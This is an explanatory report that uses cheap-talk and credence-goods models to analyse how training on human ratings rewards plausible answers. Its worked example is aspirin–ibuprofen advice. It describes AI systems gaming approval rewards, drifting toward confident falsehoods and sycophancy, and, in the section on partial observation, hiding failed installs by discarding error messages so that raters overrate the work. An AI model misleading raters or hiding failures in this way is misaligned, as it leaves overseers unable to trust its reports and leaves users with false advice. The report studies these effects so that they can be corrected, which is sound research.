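# Rewarding plausible answers: what cheap-talk and credence-goods models predict about assistants trained on human ratings

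## Training on human ratings when raters cannot check the answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then shifts the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The method was central to the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers still use it, together with newer techniques, to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant.

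The weak point of training on human ratings is the rater. A rater with no medical training and a few minutes per item can tell which of two answers about a drug reads better, but often can't tell which is true. If the false answer reads better, it gets the higher score, and training makes answers like it more common.

Economists studied this kind of problem long before language models existed. Theories of *cheap talk* deal with messages that the listener cannot verify and that do not directly affect the sender's payoff. Theories of *credence goods* deal with purchases such as surgery or car repair, where buyers cannot judge even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Both describe the conditions under which an informed adviser will or will not tell the truth to someone who cannot check.

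### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing text. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

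A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and samples from them, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. A rater reads two of these answers and marks the better one. *Rater* here means the person, or the model trained to imitate people, whose judgement of an answer becomes the training reward. Developers now use models for much of this comparison. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while those of language models are consistent but systematically biased. He adds that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

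A comparison is a relative judgement. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, and sometimes both answers are wrong. The rater still picks one, and it enters the data as the winner.

To turn these choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

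Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ, the logistic function, converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust r to minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for analysing choices between two options.

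The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The score r reflects whatever influenced the raters. Only differences in score matter, so adding a hundred points to every answer's score changes nothing, and no value of r marks an answer as correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measure. A reward of this kind is an *approval reward*, meaning that it depends on how good an answer looks to the rater, whether or not the answer is true.

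The last step adjusts the language model itself. Developers look for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The symbol π stands for the model in training, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, and π₀ is the model as it was before this step. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of the answers that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when π often produces answers that π₀ would almost never have produced. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without the penalty, training tends to find text that scores well only because the reward model has flaws. Lambert mentions rare tokens, repeated because they happen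 to raise the score.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how training shifts behaviour (they write β for the inverse, so that a larger β means more pressure):

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that climbs steeply with its score. Take two answers that π₀ produces equally often, with 73% of raters preferring A, so that the scores differ by one point. With β = 1 the trained model produces A and B in the same ratio, 73 to 27. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 88 to 12, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 to 1. A modest majority among raters can thus become near-unanimity in the model. Real training algorithms only approximate the formula, but this is the direction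 in which they push.

Developers rarely reward approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer as reward signals, and describes weighting such signals as a hard problem. How much an approval reward matters in a given assistant depends on that weighting, which companies seldom publish.

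### Two answers about aspirin and ibuprofen

Suppose someone takes low-dose aspirin every day, on a doctor's advice, to prevent a heart attack, and asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant produces two answers.

The true, cautious answer is that an occasional ibuprofen is unlikely to do harm but can weaken aspirin's protection of the heart if the user takes the two too close together. With ordinary immediate-release aspirin, the user should take the ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after the aspirin or at least 8 hours before it. No timing rule is reliable for coated aspirin, so the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist.

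The false answer is shorter and worded more confidently. It reads, "Yes, aspirin and ibuprofen are safe to take together at any time of day. Aspirin thins the blood and ibuprofen treats pain, so neither interferes with the other."

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises consumers in *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together* that they may use both drugs but should ask their doctor about timing. The FDA's *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006) gives the 30-minute and 8-hour figures and a likely mechanism. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that helps blood platelets clump. Ibuprofen temporarily occupies a nearby site on the same enzyme, and by the time it detaches, the body has cleared much of the aspirin.

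The rater sees only the question, two answers, the instructions for the job and perhaps a clock. The rater can't see the chemistry, which kind of aspirin the user has, or what happens to the user later. Nobody can feel a platelet failing to respond to aspirin, and a heart attack three years later would have many possible causes. Even the FDA didn't know how many heart attacks the combination caused. Laboratory tests had established the interference, but in 2006 the agency knew of no clinical trial designed to measure its effect on heart attacks, and the observational studies conflicted.

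The rater could look the matter up, and a pharmacist would reject the false answer in seconds. Raters who "cannot check" an answer very often could check it, but don't because of the pay and time they are given. A *check* is any step that reveals, perhaps with error, whether an answer is true. An answer's *plausibility* is the probability that a rater who has not checked it accepts it. The example assumes that the false answer is more plausible than the true one.

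That assumption may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does warn that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. But in *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, participants often, though not always, spotted the inaccurate advice. Confident or tentative wording made little difference, since they rated the chatbot as confident either way. If the false answer about aspirin gets the higher rating, its tone may matter less than its simplicity and the fact that it is what the person with the sore back hoped to hear.

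### Which answers a rater can check

Raters can check some answers immediately, such as arithmetic or code that either passes its tests or fails them. For these tasks, developers can often replace human judgement with a program that assigns the reward. Lambert reports that many developers also drop the KL penalty in this kind of training, partly because a checked reward is harder to exploit.

Even code is only partly checkable, though. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that must say whether a function contains a bug. A test can confirm that there is a bug if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, but no test can confirm that the function is correct, because it may still fail on an input that wasn't tested. Human raters also check less than they could. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave programmers ten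 minutes per program and let them write and run their own tests. In a pilot, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple. Their verdicts correlated more closely with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

Other answers can be checked later. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and a week after following repair instructions the owner knows whether the boiler runs. But the rater judges the answer before the outcome is known. For the outcome to count in training, someone must wait for it, record it and connect it with the answer that led to it.

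Some answers are almost never checked. Much medical, legal and strategic advice is of this kind, because the person who follows it sees only one outcome and never learns what other advice would have led to. These answers correspond to what economists call credence goods. Answers that can be checked quickly resemble search goods, and answers that can be checked only later resemble experience goods.

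Whether an answer can be checked depends on the rater as well as the question. The average rater has practically no way to check the advice about aspirin unaided, but could check its central claim in a minute with the FDA's page open. Shapira and colleagues draw a related contrast between rewards. If an automatic checker rewards wrong answers, someone specified it badly and can fix it, whereas a reward model fitted to preferences may reward wrong answers because it reproduces its raters' preferences quite accurately.

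### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

Economic models of advice have a *sender*, the informed party who sends a message, and a *receiver*, who reads it and acts. An AI assistant involves four parties, and the receiver changes between training and use.

| Party | What it does | Role in training | Role in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hires raters, writes their instructions, weights the rewards, sets β | Makes the rules | Makes the rules |
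| Model | Produces answers | Sender | Sender |
| Rater | Judges answers | Receiver | None |
| User | Asks and acts on the answer | Usually none | Receiver |

The model counts as informed in a limited sense. Its training text very likely included the timing rule for aspirin, so it can produce the true answer, and a suitable reward would make it do so more often.

In the textbook models, the receiver lives with the consequences of believing the message. This is true of a user who takes tablets on an assistant's advice, but a rater has only as much stake in the truth as the developer provides. In their question-answering experiment, Wen and colleagues gave raters a stake by paying them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could do this because they already had the right answers, which a developer lacks for most medical questions.

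The two receivers, users and raters, are sometimes the same people. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more flattering, and wrote afterwards that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Papers disagree about which economic model fits best. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of language models as advisers, uses cheap talk, which fits because the language model can send the false answer about aspirin as easily as the true one. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favors *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for sending messages and the receiver, knowing the rule, draws the best inference from each message. This theory partly fits a language model in use, since its weights,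 and therefore its rule, are fixed. But cheap talk is the more natural starting point, because the user does not know the rule and, during training, the rule changes with every update.

Any such model predicts an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only one on the left. Suppose that the assistant gives the all-clear on a pair of medicines only when they are harmless together, and that raters, relying on this, approve every all-clear but only some of the warnings. The raters gain nothing by changing, but the assistant would earn more approval by giving every pair the all-clear than by answering truthfully. Honest answers and trusting raters are therefore not an equilibrium under these rewards. When the rules do support an equilibrium in which the informed adviser reports what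 it knows, it is called a *truthful equilibrium*.

The model need not intend any of this. A strategy is just a rule that links situations to actions, and π is a rule that links prompts to answers. Training raises the probability of whatever earned reward, so a departure from honesty that earns more reward will become more common once sampling has produced it, whether or not anything in the model represents the rater or the reward. Biologists apply game theory to plants on the same grounds, with reproduction in place of reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which sets out correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning, states that an informative way of communicating that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, whatever the architecture. In practice it may survive for quite a while, because training runs end, the penalty holds the model near π₀,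 and if π₀ mostly answered truthfully, some of that persists. An equilibrium shows which way the rewards push a model, but only experiments can show how far a particular model has moved.

The harmful change during training is *drift*, a rise in the share of answers that are false but approved. The rest of the report addresses two questions about it. When do the economic models predict drift, given what raters can check and how they respond to what they read? And what reverses it, so that the cautious answer about the aspirin earns the higher reward?

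## How approval rewards shift a model toward plausible falsehoods

If raters apply the same standards throughout training, no matter how many of the answers they see have become false, they act as a fixed scoring rule, and we can calculate whether training raises the share of false answers.

### A toy model of approval

The model in this subsection is an illustration with invented numbers. A rater checks an answer with probability v. The check settles the matter, so the rater approves a true answer and rejects a false one. A rater who doesn't check goes by appearances, approving a true answer with probability p_T and a false one with probability p_F. Approval earns the model a reward of 1, and rejection earns 0. The average rewards are

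true answer: v + (1 − v) · p_T

false answer: (1 − v) · p_F.

Let D = p_F − p_T be the difference in plausibility. The *reward gap*, here the average reward of false answers minus that of true ones, is then (1 − v) · D − v. It is positive, so that falsehood earns more, exactly when

v < D / (1 + D).

The false answer scores D higher than the true one if the rater doesn't check and a full point lower if the rater does, so a fairly small number of checks can outweigh a moderate lead in plausibility.

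If raters who don't check approve the cautious answer about aspirin 70% of the time and the false all-clear 90% of the time, D is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. The false answer then gets more approval on average if raters check fewer than one answer in six. Even in the worst case, where raters who don't check approve every falsehood and no truths, checking half of the answers removes the advantage. Penalties for falsehoods that a check catches would lower the threshold further, as calculated in the section on audits. If true answers are at least as plausible as false ones, false answers never get more approval, even with no checks.

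A lot depends on whether D is positive. One reason to expect this is that a true answer has to include the awkward parts, such as the 8-hour wait, while a false answer can leave out whatever the rater would dislike. Assertive wording may be another reason. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and missed more of the errors in them. When a prompt made the models less assertive, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, although experts found fewer. However, the medical chatbot study described earlier found that confident wording had little effect, and D probably varies a lot between subjects and between groups of raters.

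The reward gap determines the direction of the change, and the size of the change depends on both the gap and how hard developers optimise. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If s = 1/β is the strength of optimisation, training therefore multiplies the odds of a false answer (the false share divided by the true share) by e^(s × reward gap).

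Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are false, which gives odds of 3 to 7, and s is 10. If raters check 10% of answers, the reward gap is 0.08, so the odds are multiplied by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and the false share rises to about 49%. If they check 25%, the gap is −0.1 and the false share falls to about 14%. The table gives the false share after training for other strengths.

| Share of answers checked | Reward gap | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 50 |
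|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 34% | 76% | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 32% | 49% | 96% |
| 16.7% (the threshold) | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | −0.10 | 28% | 14% | 0.3% |

Stronger optimisation amplifies the effects of both good and bad rewards. Under weak optimisation, an extra 15 percentage points of checking hardly matters, but at s = 50 it is the difference between a model that is nearly always wrong and one that is nearly always right. A developer who optimises weakly limits the damage from a bad reward but gives up most of the benefit of a good one.

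### When some falsehoods look better than others

In the toy model, all false answers earn the same average reward. In practice some are crude and some are excellent imitations of the truth, and the difference turns out to matter. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers this case. They study agreement with a mistake in the user's question, but their theorem holds for any property of an answer, including falsehood. Let g be 1 for answers that have the property and 0 for the others. Then, for a given prompt,

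share after training − share before = Cov( g, e^(s·r) ) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is taken over the same answers, and it is positive when answers with the property have a higher average e^(s·r) than those without it. The proof starts from the share after training, which is the starting average of g · e^(s·r) divided by Z. Subtracting the share before training, which is the starting average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z. The result is exact at every strength of optimisation, provided that training reaches the exact solution.

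With two classes of answers the theorem becomes easier to read. Let q be the starting share of false answers, and let M_F and M_T be the averages of e^(s·r) within the false and the true answers. The false share then changes by

q · (1 − q) · (M_F − M_T) / Z.

In the toy model with 10% checking and s = 10, this comes to 18.8 percentage points, the rise from 30% to 49%.

When s is small, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the change is roughly s · q · (1 − q) times the reward gap. Under weak optimisation, it is therefore enough to compare the average rewards of false and true answers. In the toy model, this approximation gives 1.7 points at s = 1, which is correct to one decimal place, and 16.8 points instead of 18.8 at s = 10.

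The factor q · (1 − q) is largest when the starting model gives false answers half of the time, and close to zero when its answers are nearly all true or nearly all false. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune to the effect, which is right for moderate optimisation. With a reward gap of 0.08 and s = 10, a model that starts with 1% false answers ends with 2.2%, while one that starts with 50% ends with 69%. But training multiplies the odds of a false answer by the same factor in both cases, and a large enough factor makes false answers common even if they were rare at the start. At s = 50, the model that started with 1% false answers ends with 36%. Confidence can also preserve errors, since a model that is certain of a falsehood produces almost no true answers for training to reward.

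Averages stop being a reliable guide once optimisation is strong. The function e^(s·r) rises so steeply that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others in their class. The following example is adapted from Shapira and colleagues, with the classes swapped and numbers filled in. Every true answer scores 1. Of the false answers, 99 in 100 score 0 and one in 100 scores 5, so their average is only 0.05. At s = 1 the false share falls from 30% to 28%, in line with the averages. At s = 2 it rises to 93%, and more than 99% of the remaining false answers are ones that score 5.

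A developer who sees the reward model score most sampled false answers badly could therefore be wrong to conclude that the reward favours truth. The falsehoods that matter are the ones that fool the rater best, and they may be too rare in the starting model to appear in a sample. Rare high scores can also favour the truth, as in the original example, if a few outstanding corrections score far above everything else.

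### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

The toy model rewards approval directly, but developers usually reward it through a reward model fitted to comparisons. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer is false and the other true, can then create a reward gap between false and true answers. If a rater compares two false answers about aspirin, the choice helps rank those answers but doesn't contribute to the gap.

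Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' bias in one number, written B here. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the false answer into log-odds, ln( P / (1 − P) ). B is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the average reward gap, so the bias in the comparisons carries over to the reward in full.

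The gap can be negative even when raters prefer the false answer in most mixed pairs, because log-odds also reflect how lopsided each preference is. Suppose that 90% of the false answers beat the true ones 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the false answer in 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.6 for the second, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. On average the reward model scores false answers slightly lower, even though raters choose them more often. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority is.

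A negative average gap guarantees a falling false share only under weak optimisation, which in this example means a strength below about 0.1. At s = 1, the false share already rises from 30% to 37%. Crude falsehoods pull the average gap down, but training soon removes them, leaving the ordinary ones that raters mildly prefer.

The equality between B and the reward gap also depends on the formula fitting raters' choices, which it can't do if, for instance, they prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When the fit is imperfect, the gap is still guaranteed to be positive if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With errors averaging two percentage points and δ = 0.1, B would have to exceed about 0.22. When B is below the bound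 set by ε and δ, the gap can be negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which B is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

Raters may prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the belief. Or they may share it, in which case the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person is sure to hold the belief. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is a riskier signal than the judgement of a hired rater who had never seen the question before.

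### How common the reward gap is

The theory predicts what happens when a reward gap exists, but not how often one exists. Shapira and colleagues measured how often one exists using several sets of questions, including the factual collections TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Each prompt contained some pressure toward a wrong answer. In one version, the user suggested the wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In another, the user doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

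For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user. They scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer, and it was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

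The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which is much better than a general preference for flattery would imply. But it did not favour correction on a third of the questions where users were mistaken, and that is still a large gap for optimisation to exploit.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model produces N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, but a larger N favours high-scoring answers more strongly, much as a larger s does, and a version of the covariance theorem also holds. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different model from the ones that had produced the 128 answers. As N increased, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative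 gap. A version of this model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the original did.

The best-of-N result is less surprising than it may sound, because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers. It shows that a gap measured on answers produced under artificial instructions carries over to the answers another model gives without such instructions. The comparison with the trained model addresses the main question more directly, but it involves only one pair of models.

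The 30–40% estimate is also rough. The two instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake. One of the three randomly picked prompts shown in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

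Results for other reward models are quite different. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined cases where a reward model preferred the correct answer, and measured how often that preference reversed when the user suggested a wrong one. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, the rate ranged from 25% for one reward model to 87% for another. On a different set of questions, the lowest rate was 12%. The size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the reward model and the questions people ask.

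There is also evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found that sycophancy generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations. On one test of whether models abandon correct answers, preference training added 7.2 percentage points to Tülu 3's sycophancy and nothing to SmolLM3's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such mixed findings partly reflect how researchers measure sycophancy. How often a model changes its answer depends on both how firmly it held the answer and how far the user's claim moves it, and training after the initial stage changes the first far more than the second.

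All of this is consistent with the covariance theorem, which describes only how the last stage changes the model it starts with. But it means the theorem may explain a fairly small part of the sycophancy that users encounter in the finished model.

### A minimal correction and what it requires

If the reward favours agreement with mistakes, an obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues work out how much. They require that training not raise the share of agreeing answers above its starting level on prompts where the user is wrong. Among all models that satisfy this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one, and developers can reach it by running ordinary training with a penalty λ on every answer that agrees with the mistake:

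λ = max{ 0, (1/s) · ln( M_F / M_T ) }.

M_F and M_T are again the averages of e^(s·r), here for agreeing and correcting answers respectively. If agreement has no advantage, the penalty is zero. In the toy model with 10% checking, λ is 0.08, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the false share at 30%.

This minimal correction stops the false share from growing but doesn't reduce it. It also penalizes every agreeing answer equally, so training still favors the highest-scoring ones among them. In the earlier example with rare high-scoring falsehoods, at s = 2, the correction would hold false answers at 30%, but the kind that best fools the rater would still grow from 1% of them before training to over 99%, making falsehoods much harder for users to spot.

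Another difficulty is deciding which answers to penalise. Shapira and colleagues stress that this requires a reliable detector of agreement, and that agreement is often hard to detect because an answer can endorse a view through what it emphasises or leaves out. Any real detector makes errors, and training pushes the model toward answers that exploit them. Suppose the detector in the toy model misses one false answer in ten. The false share rises only from 30% to 32% at s = 10, but it reaches 73% at s = 50, where the detector misses about six in seven of the false answers.

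The penalty also applies only where the user is wrong, so the developer must know which beliefs are false as well as which answers agree with them. This is easy for questions with an answer key. Checking the advice about aspirin takes a pharmacist, and a developer who has the pharmacist's verdict could put it directly into the reward. The correction is therefore most useful where developers can check a sample of questions and hope that a penalty fitted to the sample will work on others. Shapira and colleagues derive a uniform penalty because a separate one for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not generalise. They haven't trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

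### Raters who see only part of what happened

Assistants increasingly install software, search the web and edit files as well as answer questions, and a rater often sees only a summary or a log of what they did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards in this situation. It assumes a fairly sophisticated rater who, on seeing a log, considers everything that might have produced it, assigns each possibility a probability, and judges the work by its average value over those possibilities. This average is the work's *apparent value*, as opposed to its true value. If a given course of events always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the model to maximise apparent value.

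The rater overestimates the work when it appears more valuable than it is, and underestimates it when it appears less valuable than it is. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure. A model shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best behaviour, the rater overestimates its work by more on average and the work appears more valuable. It shows *overjustification* if, by the same comparison, the rater underestimates its work by less on average but the work's true value is lower.

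Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP, using the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that his parents see him working while they try to watch television, is overjustification. Economists study a similar behaviour called costly signalling, in which people accept a loss to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that in overjustification the person watching bears the loss, while the model's own reward goes up.

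In their central theorem, Lang and colleagues prove that a model trained on apparent value must show at least one of the two failures if its behaviour isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best. For any behaviour, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one lowers true value without lowering apparent value, so this difference grows. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall.

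In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure by discarding the error messages. If the attempt succeeds half of the time, an agent that reports failures openly earns 3.5 points on average and one that hides them earns 3. But after a hidden failure the log shows only the driver, and the rater can't tell whether the agent failed or never tried. A rater who thinks the two equally likely values the hiding agent's work at 4.5 points on average, so training favours hiding. Training stops favouring it only if the rater is more than five-sixths certain that a log without CUDA means a failure was hidden, and few people are that suspicious.

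But more suspicion doesn't always help. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install the package NumPy, which again works half of the time. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can request a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes reading it. The rater knows that a silent log means either a quiet success or no attempt. The table shows average values, calculated from the paper's formulas, for a rater who assigns a 10% probability to quiet success and for one who assigns 90%.

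| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs it with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The quiet installation is best, but neither rater's feedback leads to it. The suspicious rater's feedback leads to overjustification, where the agent produces a long, unnecessary log. An agent trained on the trusting rater's feedback doesn't attempt the installation and lets the rater assume it succeeded. Simulated agents that Lang and colleagues trained on such feedback behaved almost exactly as the formulas predict.

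The same definitions apply to written answers. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the rater either approves or rejects it. The average overestimation is then the share of answers that are false but approved, and drift is a rise in that share. The average underestimation is the share of answers that are true but rejected. A model could reduce underestimation by adding a page of enzyme chemistry to the cautious answer about aspirin, which might convince the rater but make the answer less useful to someone with a sore back.

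Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for what raters don't see, using four small simulations in which they knew exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log. Ordinary training failed in all four, and training that took these beliefs into account found the truly best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its failures, because a successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. A developer therefore can't infer from the rater's choices how much the rater values one setting over the other. Where the choices do provide enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs would do only limited harm. But real developers would have to work out those beliefs for many raters and for far more complicated tasks.

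The paper also shows that the incentive to mislead disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons correctly from each observation, because apparent value then equals true value on average. Such a rater would know how often the agent hides its failures and would rate silent logs lower to match. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since the rater's beliefs would have to keep up with every change in the model during training. Still, the result shows that the drift in this section happens because the rater doesn't adjust as the model changes. In the toy model, raters still approve 90% of unchecked falsehoods even after nearly half of all answers are false.

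## Cheap talk: what a reader who knows the incentives can learn

The raters described so far keep the same standards however unreliable the answers become. In the theory of cheap talk, by contrast, the receiver knows what the sender wants, works out when such a sender would send each message, and interprets the message accordingly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a biased sender can still communicate to such a receiver.

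### An adviser who wants a little more

Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of a client's savings belongs in stocks. This share is the *state*, ω. As far as the client knows, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, which costs nothing and which the client can't verify, and the client then chooses a share a, the *action*. Their payoffs are

client: −(a − ω)²

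adviser: −(a − ω − b)².

The client wants the amount she invests to match the state. The adviser wants her to invest b more than that, perhaps because he earns commission on stocks. The number b is his *bias*.

If the client believed every figure, the adviser would report ω + b. A client who knew this would subtract b, the adviser would respond by adding 2b, and so on without end. Exact reports are therefore not an equilibrium with any positive bias. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the adviser divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.

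Call the cut-offs between intervals 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A client who learns only that the state lies between t_(j−1) and t_j does best to choose the midpoint, a_j = (t_(j−1) + t_j)/2. An adviser who sees a state exactly at the cut-off t_j must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If he preferred the upper one, so would an adviser with a slightly lower state, and the cut-off would be in the wrong place. His ideal action, t_j + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

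t_j + b = (a_j + a_(j+1))/2 = (t_(j−1) + 2t_j + t_(j+1))/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_(j+1) − t_j = (t_j − t_(j−1)) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ, all N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

If b = 1/20, the adviser wants the client to invest five percentage points more than is best for the client. At most three intervals are possible, because 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1, and it is 0.6 for N = 3 but 1.2 for N = 4. The three intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. The client invests about 7%, 30% or 73%, depending on the message.

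Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, always including *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither party can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores whatever the sender says and would learn nothing by listening. The table gives average losses (payoffs without the minus sign) for b = 1/20.

| What the adviser reveals | Cut-offs | Client's loss | Adviser's loss |
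|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | none | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| One of two intervals | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| One of three intervals | 2/15, 7/15 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The exact state (not an equilibrium) | | 0 | 0.0025 |

Crawford and Sobel show that, under fairly general conditions, both parties do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also show that the client does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling.

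The adviser's own bias hurts him. He would lose only 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting exactly, but he loses about seven times as much because the client knows he would exaggerate. His most precise message is the one that goes against his interest. "Very little in stocks" narrows the state to a range of 13 percentage points, while "mostly stocks" leaves a range of 53.

### Vague advice that is right on average

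When the client hears the top message, she invests 73%, the average of the states in which the adviser sends it. Over all states, her investment and the right share both average 50%, so the adviser's wish for five points more has no effect on her average investment. But it makes the advice less precise. Her typical error (the square root of her average loss) is about 13 percentage points, compared with 29 if she had no advice.

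The model thus predicts a different failure from drift. An adviser of this kind ends up giving vague advice to a reader who understands him. She loses information she could have used, but he fails to make her believe something false.

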